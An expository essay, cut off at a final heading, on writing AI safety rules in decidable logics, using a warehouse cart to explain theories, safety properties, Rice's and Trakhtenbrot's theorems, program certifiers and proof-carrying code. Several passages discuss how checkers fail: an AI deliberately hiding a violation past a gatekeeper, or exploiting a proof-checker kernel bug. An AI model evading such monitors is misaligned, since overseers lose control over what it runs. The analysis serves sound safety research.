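# Specifying AI Goals and Safety Rules in Decidable Logics, and What Such Specifications Leave Unfixed

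## What a formal specification is and what it could fix

A formal specification is a text in a mathematical language that defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Avigad's *Foundations* (2021), a survey of the logics behind proof-checking programs, explains how engineers use such specifications to verify hardware and software. They describe the system mathematically, write a formal specification of the properties it should have, and then prove that the system meets the specification.

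Some researchers want to write AI systems' goals and prohibitions in a language so restricted that a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. Designers could then find out whether any two rules conflict, or whether a new rule adds anything to the old ones. These checks would not show whether the rules refer to the things the designers had in mind, because a program can determine what follows from the rules even if nothing in them settles what the word "person" or the letter *a* stands for.

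### A cart with two rules

Take a driverless cart in a warehouse. It must slow down when a person is near, and it shares two loading bays, a and b, with other vehicles. Its designers might write two rules:

G(near → slow)

G(¬(Cart(a) ∧ Other(a)) ∧ ¬(Cart(b) ∧ Other(b)))

G means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Cart(a) is short for "the cart is in bay a", and Other(a) for "another vehicle is in bay a". The formulas therefore require the cart to be slow whenever a person is near, and never to share a bay with another vehicle. The notation is linear temporal logic, a language for describing how a system runs step by step. Its smallest parts, such as "near" and "slow", are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements with no inner structure. The formulas don't specify how close a person must be to count as near, or which sensor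 decides it.

### Languages, structures and theories

The basic definitions of logic are easier to see with time left out, so freeze the warehouse at one moment.

A first-order language has variables, the equality sign, "and", "or", "not", the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"), and relation and function symbols, each with a fixed number of arguments. A constant is a function symbol with no arguments, so it acts as a name. The frozen warehouse needs two constants, a and b, and two one-argument relation symbols, Cart and Other. A sentence is a formula whose variables all fall under a quantifier. For example, ∀x ¬(Cart(x) ∧ Other(x)) is a sentence, while Cart(x) is a formula but not a sentence, since it is true of some bays and false of others.

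These symbols have no meaning until a structure gives them one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* defines a structure as a set of objects, called the domain, with one element of the domain for each constant, a relation on the domain for each relation symbol, and a function for each function symbol. In one structure for the warehouse, the domain contains the north bay and the south bay, a names the north bay, b names the south bay, Cart is true of the north bay alone, and Other is true of nothing. In this structure, Cart(a) is true and ∃x Other(x) is false.

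A theory is a set of sentences that already contains everything provable from it. In practice someone writes down a few axioms and the theory is whatever follows. For the bays, four will do:

- a ≠ b (the names stand for different bays)
- ∀x (x = a ∨ x = b) (there are no other bays)
- ∀x ¬(Cart(x) ∧ Other(x)) (no bay holds the cart and another vehicle)
- ∀x ∀y (Cart(x) ∧ Cart(y) → x = y) (the cart is in at most one bay)

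The last of these axioms is easy to forget. Each bay can be empty, hold the cart or hold another vehicle, which makes nine arrangements. Without the axiom, the specification allows all nine, including one with the cart in both bays at once. The axiom rules that one out, leaving eight.

Counting "arrangements" this way ignores which objects fill the roles. Logicians make this idea exact by calling two structures isomorphic when some one-to-one matching of their domains carries every relation, function and named element of one onto its counterpart in the other. Suppose a second structure has a naming the south bay, b naming the north bay, and the cart in the south bay. Matching each bay with the opposite one shows that this structure is isomorphic to the one above.

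Elementary equivalence is a looser relation than isomorphism. Two structures are elementarily equivalent when exactly the same first-order sentences are true in both. Isomorphic structures are always elementarily equivalent. The converse also holds for finite structures like the two bays, because one long first-order sentence can list how many objects there are and what is true of each.

Two structures with infinite domains can satisfy the same sentences without being isomorphic. Suppose the cart's designers measure distance along an aisle in a language with only 0, 1, + and ≤. They may have the real numbers in mind, but Avigad notes that the rational numbers have the same theory in this language. Only the real line has a point √2 metres from the gate, yet no sentence of the language is true on one line and false on the other. (If the language also had multiplication, the sentence "some number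 times itself is 2" would be true of the reals and false of the rationals.) The two lines are not isomorphic, since one can list the rationals one by one but not the reals.

An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself, a rearrangement of the objects that leaves every relation and function unchanged. An object is definable when some formula is true of it and of nothing else in the domain. If we drop the names a and b from the language and keep only Cart and Other, swapping the north and south bays is an automorphism while both are empty, so any formula true of the north bay is also true of the south bay. Once the cart drives into the north bay, the swap no longer preserves Cart, so it is not an automorphism, and the formula Cart(x) defines the north bay.

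### Complete proof systems, complete theories and decidable theories

Logicians use the word "complete" for two different things, and people often mix up both with "decidable".

A proof system is complete when it contains a proof of everything that follows from the axioms, where "follows" means "is true in every structure in which the axioms are true". Kurt Gödel showed that the usual proof rules of first-order logic are complete in this sense, whatever the axioms. The word has a different meaning for theories. A theory is complete when it is consistent and, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation is a theorem. A theory is decidable when an algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether that sentence is a theorem.

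The four bay axioms show the difference. They are first-order, so Gödel's result applies to them. They do not form a complete theory, because Cart(a) is true in some of the eight arrangements and false in others, so neither Cart(a) nor its negation is a theorem. The axioms should leave this open, since the cart moves. The theory is still decidable, because a program can test any sentence by evaluating it in each of the eight arrangements. The sentence is a theorem exactly when it is true in all of them. If the designers add Cart(a) and Other(b) as axioms, only one arrangement remains and the theory becomes complete.

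So a theory can be decidable without being complete. But a complete theory is decidable if a program can list its axioms, by a short argument that Avigad also gives. To decide whether a sentence A is a theorem, the program works in stages n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage n, it writes out every proof of at most n symbols that uses only the first n axioms, and checks whether any of them ends in A or ¬A. Because the theory is complete, A or ¬A has a proof, and the program eventually finds one. If it finds a proof of A, then A is a theorem. If it finds a proof of ¬A, then A is not a theorem, because the theory is consistent.

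The argument puts no limit on how long the search takes, so it establishes that a decision procedure exists without supplying a practical one. The proviso about the axioms also matters. The set of all sentences true in any given structure is a complete theory, because each sentence is either true or false there. It is harder to find axioms that a program can list and from which all of those sentences follow.

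### Rules that fail at an identifiable moment

The cart's actual rules concern whole runs rather than single moments. A run is an infinite sequence of states, each recording which atomic propositions hold at that step. The definitions above still apply, because a run is itself a structure. In *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2023) take the time points 0, 1, 2, … as the domain, with their usual order and one relation for each atomic proposition. The slow-down rule then becomes an ordinary first-order sentence, ∀t (Near(t) → Slow(t)).

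This rule is distinctive because a violation can't be repaired. If a person is near and the cart is going fast at step 40, the run breaks the rule whatever the cart does next. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this kind of rule formally. It treats a property as the set of acceptable infinite runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning u such that, for every infinite continuation v, the run uv is also outside P. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. In the example, the states from step 0 to step 40 form a bad prefix. The bay rule is also a safety property. It is a case of mutual exclusion, a standard example for Alpern and Schneider, in which two processes must never be in a critical section of their programs at the same time.

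A quick test identifies many safety properties. The first step is to rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only in front of atomic propositions. If the only temporal operators in the result are G and X ("at the next step"), the formula expresses a safety property, as Kupferman and Vardi report from earlier work by Sistla. The slow-down rule becomes G(¬near ∨ slow) and passes. So does a looser version that gives the cart one step to brake, G(near → X slow).

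By contrast, the rule F(Cart(a) ∨ Cart(b)) has no bad prefixes. It requires the cart to get a bay eventually (F means "at some moment, now or later"), and a cart that has waited ten thousand steps may still get one at the next step. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property when every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. With a deadline, as in "the cart gets a bay within a hundred steps", the rule becomes a safety property, because a hundred steps without a bay are a bad prefix. Many requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the cart waits outside until a bay is free" combines "it does not enter before a bay is free" with "a bay eventually becomes free".

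The distinction matters when checking a system while it runs, because a monitor has only ever observed a finite beginning of the run. Bollig (2026) shows in *Runtime Verification* that a monitor for the slow-down rule can detect a violation but can never certify that the rule will always hold. For the "eventually" rule, a monitor can confirm success but can never report failure. If the rule is that the cart must keep returning to bay a forever, no finite observation can establish whether the rule is satisfied or violated.

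"Safety" here describes the form of a requirement, not whether the requirement is a good one. G(near → ¬slow), which requires the cart to speed past people, is as much a safety property as the sensible rule. A cart switched off in a corner satisfies both of the original rules. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

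### What a specification could fix

The designers might hope that their axioms and rules fix at least three things: the form of the domain, the element that each constant names, and the things in the world that the symbols stand for.

The form of the domain is the part closest to ordinary mathematics. If all the structures in which the axioms are true are isomorphic, logicians call the theory categorical, and the form is fixed. The bay axioms fix the number of bays at two and deliberately leave the traffic open. The distance language leaves more open than its designers intended. Its theory is complete, and Avigad lists it among the decidable ones, so a program can settle every sentence about distances that the designers can write. But the answers are the same for the rational line as for the real one, a mild case of a theory being true of an unintended structure.

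Axioms can fix the form of the domain and still leave open which element a constant names. Suppose the north bay has a weak floor, and the designers, who think of a as the north bay, add a rule that the cart never takes a heavy load into a. In any structure where the four axioms are true, they remain true if a and b swap the elements they name, so they don't settle which bay a names. The new rule doesn't settle it either, because if a names the south bay, the rule only keeps heavy loads out of the south bay. The designers could add a relation symbol Gate, meant for the bay beside the gate, and an axiom that Gate is true of a and of nothing else. Swapping the bays would then no longer be an automorphism, and Gate(x) would define the right bay, provided Gate is true of that bay.

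That condition concerns the warehouse itself, not just the text. All four bay axioms are also true in a structure whose domain is a pair of gloves. In this structure, a names the left glove and b the right one, Cart is true of whatever is on the table, Other is true of whatever is in the drawer, and only the left glove is on the table. The structure is isomorphic to a pair of bays with the cart in one of them, so any further sentence that ruled out the gloves would also rule out the bays.

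An interpretation is missing here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses that term for the added information about what the words in a sentence mean, without which the sentence is neither true nor false. According to the same entry, the geometer Moritz Pasch insisted in 1882 that the axioms of geometry give no information about the meanings of "point" and "line". Avigad requires that users of any formal language be convinced that its expressions represent what they intend, and bases that conviction on intuition, training and respect for mathematical tradition.

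Philosophers still dispute whether a formal text could ever determine its own interpretation. In the warehouse, people supply the interpretation with sensors, maps and paint. Suppose the cart finds bay a by a letter painted on the floor, and one night a crew repaints the two letters and swaps them by mistake. The specification is unchanged, but the next morning the cart takes its heavy loads onto the weak floor.

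## Deciding whether to restrict the language to a decidable one

The main reason to restrict the language to a decidable one is that a program can then always confirm that two rules don't conflict when they don't. Suppose the cart's designers want to know whether two rules conflict. In any language with a complete proof system, a program can search through proofs until it derives a contradiction from the rules. It will eventually find one if the rules conflict, but it may run forever if they don't. After a week, the designers can't tell whether the rules are compatible or the contradiction just needs a longer proof. In a decidable language, there is a program that always stops with an answer. This matters most when nobody is there to stop the search, for example when an AI system has to accept or refuse a new rule while it is running.

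Restricting the language to a decidable one limits what it can express. For instance, the theory of the whole numbers with addition is decidable, but including multiplication makes it undecidable. Writing the rules in a decidable language also doesn't settle the designers' main question, whether the cart's control program obeys them.

### Rice's theorem

The slow-down rule G(near → slow) is written in linear temporal logic, which is decidable. But no algorithm can determine, for every control program, whether it obeys even this one formula.

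The obstacle is the halting problem. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program K that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts on its own text. K loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. K would therefore halt on its own text exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't, so D can't exist.

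Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost everything about a program's behaviour. Let P be a set of computable functions that contains at least one computable function but not all of them. (A program that loops on some inputs still computes a function here, one with no value on those inputs.) By the theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes is in P. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program that never halts on any input computes a function outside P (if not, the same argument works with P's complement), and pick a program q whose function is in P. For any machine M and input w, we can build a new program that first simulates M on w and then, if the simulation finishes, behaves like q. The new program's function is in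 P exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that tests membership in P would solve the halting problem.

The theorem is about what programs do, so it doesn't apply to facts about their text, such as whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines. It also doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program.

To get a guaranteed answer, the designers have to describe the cart in the decidable language too. If a formula S captures everything the cart can do, then the cart obeys the slow-down rule exactly when S → G(near → slow) is a theorem, which a program can determine. A controller that switches between a dozen modes can be described this way. But no procedure can produce an exact temporal-logic description of every program, because it would decide properties that Rice's theorem shows to be undecidable. Restricting the language therefore restricts the systems as well as the rules.

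### How much a checker must miss

Rice's theorem doesn't show in which direction a checker fails, or how badly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out for a gatekeeper that reads small programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. Every verdict must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

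- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of outputs whichever value a secret bit has.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

For safety, every violation has a certificate. The number of steps before the forbidden operation is enough, since the gatekeeper can run the program for that long. But no system of certificates covers all the safe programs and no others, even though this gatekeeper, unlike a runtime monitor, can read the code. A program that simulates some machine and performs the forbidden operation if the machine halts is safe exactly when the machine never halts. Certificates for all safe programs would therefore confirm every case of not halting, which would make the halting problem decidable.

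For confidentiality and response, certificates can't exactly cover either the compliant programs or the violating ones. If a program has published a 0 for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, it may be leaking the secret or may just be slow. For response, compliance involves infinitely many inputs and a violation is an endless wait. In general, certificates can exactly cover a class of programs if and only if membership always shows in some finite record of visible behaviour and a program can list the records that count. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends writing rules, where possible, so that a program complies by visibly doing something, such as running a brake test before it first moves the cart.

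Many safe programs are easy to certify, such as those whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. But Pérez-Acle proves that if a rulebook never certifies an unsafe program and its checking code is n bits long, it fails to certify some safe program of about n bits, and shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, it would have certified an unsafe one. Since it never does that, there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four working certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its certifier.

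A time limit makes all three rules decidable. If the rule is only that nothing forbidden happens in the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check. In the worst case, though, no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, so any verdict that comes well before the deadline is wrong. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the whole run was right every time, and the other seven were wrong at every limit.

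These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle also measured how rare they are among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test run of 8 steps missed 30.2%, and a run of 32 steps missed 0.2%. With 128 steps or more, the test missed no unsafe programs of any length. For confidentiality, the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs however long it ran. Those programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs, so one run was always ahead at the cut-off.

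These figures are less reassuring if a capable AI system writes the programs. Random instructions rarely hide a violation for long, but such a system could deliberately hide one long enough to get past the gatekeeper. The figures also come from tiny programs, and a test of any fixed length will start missing violations again as programs grow.

### Finite systems as a way out

All of these proofs need programs with unlimited memory or time, which no real cart has. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI designers should therefore avoid infinite sets altogether. Over a finite domain, a program can replace "for all" with a long "and", and "there is" with a long "or". With two bays, the axiom

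∀x ¬(Cart(x) ∧ Other(x))

becomes

¬(Cart(a) ∧ Other(a)) ∧ ¬(Cart(b) ∧ Other(b)),

and the program only has to look up which of these basic statements are true. The theory of any fixed finite structure is therefore decidable.

Hibbard then argues from physics that every statement about an agent and its surroundings belongs to a theory with a finite domain, because on one estimate the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. One attraction of a finite domain is that it avoids a problem for agents that build their own successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent reasoning in ordinary arithmetic can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. Their result depends on Gödel's theorem about consistency proofs, and Hibbard found no counterpart of that theorem for finite domains.

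Hibbard concedes that an agent may not have the resources to carry out the procedure, and would then have to search for proofs it might not find. This is a large concession, because a controller with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle's lower bound also applies here, so a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. A finite system is checkable in practice only if it is small or has a structure that the checker can exploit.

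*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that always halt. It assumes a "judge", a function that returns whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for an arbitrary AI system whether all its outputs pass. But a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of L bits always halts, so a verifier could try all 2ᴸ inputs. Because this is infeasible for realistic L, the paper also suggests running the judge on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. On the cart, such a filter would change the command "fast" to "slow" whenever a person is near.

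The guarantee no longer holds when the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting on its own results. Each step still halts, but the loop may not, and a judge of single outputs doesn't evaluate the sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They note that this makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned. The same filter with a different judge would produce a provably misaligned system.

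### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the finite case

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness doesn't help, because of a theorem Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In a first-order language with at least one two-argument relation symbol, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure. This is surprising because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, a program can list the sentences that are true in every structure, finite or infinite, by listing proofs.

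The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a grid of time steps and memory cells, M's starting state, its rules for moving from one step to the next, and a step at which it halts. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. A program that could list every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore identify every machine that never halts.

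Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI systems to finite, halting machines does not get rid of undecidability. The paper grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, but it is undecidable whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita holds that a general AI system needs a guarantee covering all of these configurations because it could modify itself into any of them.

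This reply doesn't refute the proposal of Melo and colleagues, which is about checking one machine at a time. The argument from self-modification is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to a system that can add memory without limit. If the cart's controller rewrites its own code inside a fixed memory, the code is part of the memory's contents, and each rewrite is a step from one state of the same finite machine to another. A complete check of that machine covers every later version. Any cap on memory leaves finitely many configurations to check, though perhaps far too many to check in practice.

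Even without a cap, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. An ordinary proof from the axioms can still show that a rule holds in structures of every size. The theorem also depends on that two-argument relation symbol. The language for the frozen warehouse has only Cart and Other, which take one argument each, and for such languages truth in all finite structures is decidable. The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict the language.

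Gumbau Mezquita is more convincing in arguing, like Pérez-Acle, that even a single finite system can be intractable to check. The paper also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its next self-modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status" and requires that the modification step make some safe programs unsafe. The result doesn't apply to fixed finite machines, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can also avoid it by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications.

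Another theorem in the paper shows that a program can pass any finite set of tests and misbehave on every other input. This limit applies to checkers that only observe behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes, arguing that a verifier can inspect only part of an infinite range of inputs. But a verifier that reads code can cover all inputs at once, for example by confirming that the cart's program contains no "fast" command.

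### Requiring a proof instead

Designers can also keep an expressive language and stop requiring that every question have an answer. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI systems write programs together with formal proofs that the programs meet human-written specifications, and that hardware run only programs with such proofs. This idea is known as proof-carrying code. The paper's logic is standard set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics and is undecidable.

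The approach works because checking a proof is decidable even when finding one isn't. A proof is a finite list of lines, and the checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for set theory that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People need to understand the specification and the checker, but they don't need to understand the proof or trust the system that found it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program meets the specification. The designers write programs that are meant to be provable, and the hardware won't run a program without a valid proof.

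The hardware also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle counts proof-carrying code among the methods that exclude infinitely many safe programs, and Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI system could not take legitimate actions whose proofs are too long. This seems to matter little for a warehouse cart, because its designers can choose a controller that is easy to verify. It would matter more for a system whose usefulness depends on doing things nobody has planned for.

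Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. The claim is true for a single finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that it fails for a property meant to hold on machines of every finite size. Some sentences are true in every finite structure but have no proof, because they are false only in infinite structures, which no attacker can build.

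### What the Lean proofs of 2026 change

In 2023 the weak point of this plan was finding the proofs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Interviewed for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he recalled that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

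On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model Claude in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full. Two independent checkers accepted it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Lean's logic is undecidable, so no procedure guaranteed in advance that the search for a proof would end.

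The result even changes which programs a gatekeeper could approve. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a computer can test one whole number at a time. A control program could run these tests and drive the cart at full speed past people only if a number fails. No amount of testing could have shown that this program is safe, but since November a proof of its safety can build on Alpöge's proof.

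Verifying control software is a different task from proving a famous conjecture, and there is less evidence that AI can do it. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that an AI model built for writing Lean proofs scanned 57 open-source software projects and found five previously unknown bugs. Finding bugs is useful, but it is far from proving that a whole system meets its specification.

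The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar, who had posted the refutation, then found that the same method made Lean accept a plain falsehood. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step, had skipped a test it should have run. The developers released a fix on 28 July, the day they received the report, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). An AI system trying to get an unsafe program past proof-checking hardware would need only one such bug. Using several independent checkers makes this harder. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

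These results weaken the practical argument for decidable languages, since proofs that were too difficult or expensive to find a few years ago are now feasible. They don't affect the argument from negative answers, because when an AI prover fails to find a conflict between two rules, the designers still don't know whether there is one. The prover might find an example showing that the rules are compatible, but it isn't guaranteed to.

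The cart's designers could use both approaches. They could write the rules in temporal logic, so that a program can always determine whether a new rule conflicts with the old ones. They could then ask an AI system for a control program with a Lean proof that it obeys the rules, and keep the cart parked if no proof arrives.

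## Choosing a theory for quantities and counts

The slow-down rule treats "near" as a yes-or-no statement, but whether a person is too near depends on numbers. A cart going 2 metres per second needs more room to stop than one going 1 metre per second. To express this in a rule, the designers have to choose a theory of numbers, and intuition is a poor guide to which theories are decidable. Adding multiplication makes the theory of the whole numbers undecidable but leaves the theory of the real numbers decidable.

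### Eliminating the braking time

Suppose the cart moves at speed v and its brakes reduce the speed at a constant rate a. After t seconds of braking its speed is v − at, and it has covered a distance of vt − ½at². The statement "there is a time at which the cart has stopped within distance d" becomes

∃t (t ≥ 0 ∧ v = at ∧ 2vt − at² ≤ 2d).

(Doubling the last inequality gets rid of the fraction.) Assume that v is not negative and a is positive.

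Quantifier elimination means rewriting a formula into an equivalent one without "for all" and "there is". Here the equation v = at leaves only one candidate for t, namely v/a, which is never negative. The language has no division sign, so multiply the inequality by a instead, which gives 2v(at) − (at)² ≤ 2ad. Now replace at with v. The left side becomes 2v² − v², and what remains is

v² ≤ 2ad.

The time t no longer appears. For v = 2 and a = 1 the condition is 4 ≤ 2d, so the cart needs at least 2 metres. This agrees with the original formula, since the cart stops after 2 seconds and covers 4 − 2 = 2 metres.

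Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, recall Alfred Tarski's theorem that elimination always works for the real numbers with ≤, 0, 1, + and ·. When there is no equation to solve for t, elimination uses the signs of polynomials. A polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots and changes sign only at them, so any finite set of polynomials produces finitely many patterns of signs along the line. Polynomial conditions on the coefficients determine which patterns occur. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c.

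A program can use this to decide any sentence by eliminating its quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. It treats "for all x, P" as "there is no x for which P is false". Take the sentence "at every speed up to 2, a cart with a = 1 can stop within 1.5 metres". Eliminating t leaves ∀v (0 ≤ v ≤ 2 → v² ≤ 3), and eliminating v leaves 4 ≤ 3, which is false. Because every sentence can be reduced to true or false in this way, the theory of the reals is complete as well as decidable, although structures other than the real line also satisfy it.

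"Some z has z² = x" means that x is not negative, and no quantifier-free formula could express that without the ≤ sign.

### Counting crates

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers with addition and order. A variable can be multiplied by a fixed number, because 3x is short for x + x + x, but not by a variable. The formula ∃x (x + x = y) means that y is even. A quantifier-free formula about y alone can only compare multiples of y with fixed numbers, so once y is large enough, the formula is always true or always false. Evenness keeps alternating as y grows, so no quantifier-free formula in this language can express it, and quantifier elimination fails.

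In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger solved this problem by adding a predicate "m divides …" for every positive number m (Haase, Krishna and colleagues, 2024, *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic*). Each predicate could already be defined with quantifiers in the old language, but adding them makes it possible to eliminate quantifiers from every formula. The formula above becomes 2 | y.

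Suppose the cart carries crates in pairs, and a customer wants at least y and at most z crates. Some load fits the order when

∃x (y ≤ 2x ∧ 2x ≤ z).

If x could be any real number, this would reduce to y ≤ z. For whole numbers the smallest possible load is y crates if y is even and y + 1 if y is odd, so the result is

(2 | y ∧ y ≤ z) ∨ (2 | y + 1 ∧ y + 1 ≤ z).

An order for exactly three crates fails, as it should.

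The general method resembles this example. Given a lower bound τ ≤ ax, the procedure tries x = (τ + s)/a for finitely many small shifts s, adding the condition that a divides τ + s. Another constraint bx ≤ ρ then becomes b(τ + s) ≤ aρ. *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination* (2025) explains that, because of these multiplications, a naive procedure roughly squares the coefficients each time it eliminates a variable, which doubles their number of digits. After twenty variables, one-digit coefficients could have grown to a million digits. But the coefficients follow the same pattern as in a well-known method for solving linear equations, where a common factor can be divided out at each step, and this prevents such rapid growth.

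### How long elimination takes

The best known bound on eliminating all quantifiers from a formula of length n over the reals is doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2^n) steps. *Quantifier elimination for the reals with a predicate* reports that the corresponding bound for Presburger arithmetic is triply exponential, roughly 2^(2^(2^n)), and that this is essentially the best possible. Taken literally, 2^(2^n) is already about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. But the braking formula is longer than 10 symbols, and eliminating its quantifiers took three lines, so the bounds are a poor guide to how much work any particular short formula needs.

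The number of switches between "for all" and "there is" in a formula greatly affects how much computation it takes to decide it. *Devil's Games and QR* (Meijer, de Mesmay and colleagues, 2025) shows how short formulas force large numbers. The equations x₀ = 2, x₁ = x₀², and so on up to x₁₀ = x₉² have only one solution, in which x₁₀ has 309 digits. Alternating quantifiers add another exponential. Suppose Ψ(x, y) says that x is a huge power of y. Writing "Ψ(x, t) and Ψ(t, y)" squares the exponent but doubles the formula. Writing "for each of the pairs (x, t) and (t, y), Ψ holds" uses Ψ only once, so the formula grows slowly while the numbers become triply exponential. Storing one of these numbers in binary takes a doubly exponential number of bits.

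Rules with many alternations can come up in ordinary tasks. In the packing game of Meijer and colleagues, two players take turns placing polygonal pieces in a container, and a player who can't place a piece loses. Determining who can win is as hard as deciding arbitrary sentences about the reals, which takes at least exponential time in the worst case. If the cart and another vehicle took turns loading a shared bay, whether the cart can always finish, wherever the other vehicle puts its crates, would be a question of this kind.

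Removing quantifiers takes less time when a formula has few alternations. Every earlier procedure for Presburger arithmetic took doubly exponential time to remove a single block of "there is" quantifiers, and a published claim held that this was unavoidable. Haase and colleagues found that the claim was wrong and gave a singly exponential procedure. They proved that if a system of inequalities Ax ≤ b has a whole-number solution, it has one of the form x = Db + d, where the entries of D and d are fractions whose size depends only on A. There are only exponentially many such D and d, so a program can try them all. In the example of the pairs of crates, x had this form, since it was either y/2 or y/2 + ½.

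Quantifier-free Presburger questions are in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. If the questions can have one block of "there is" quantifiers followed by one block of "for all" quantifiers, the problem is complete for NEXP, the analogous class with exponentially long proofs.

For the reals, the problem of deciding statements with a single block of "there is" quantifiers was long known only to lie between NP and PSPACE, the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open the question of whether this problem belongs to the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE. Problems in that class can be solved by asking whether most of an exponentially large set of candidates pass a test. The test may itself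 ask such questions, to a fixed depth. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026), a manuscript dated 29 September and written almost entirely by ChatGPT, proved that the problem does belong to the counting hierarchy, as does the version with any fixed number of quantifier blocks. OpenAI released a similar proof a week later, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among the company's results in theoretical computer science. This places the problem more precisely but doesn't give the cart's designers a faster program.

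The exponential lower bound for the full theory of the reals needs no unproved assumption. Nobody has a comparable bound for the quantifier-free problems in NP. Many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that certain problems in NP are too hard to solve quickly, but Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has proved it false.

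### Additions that make a theory undecidable

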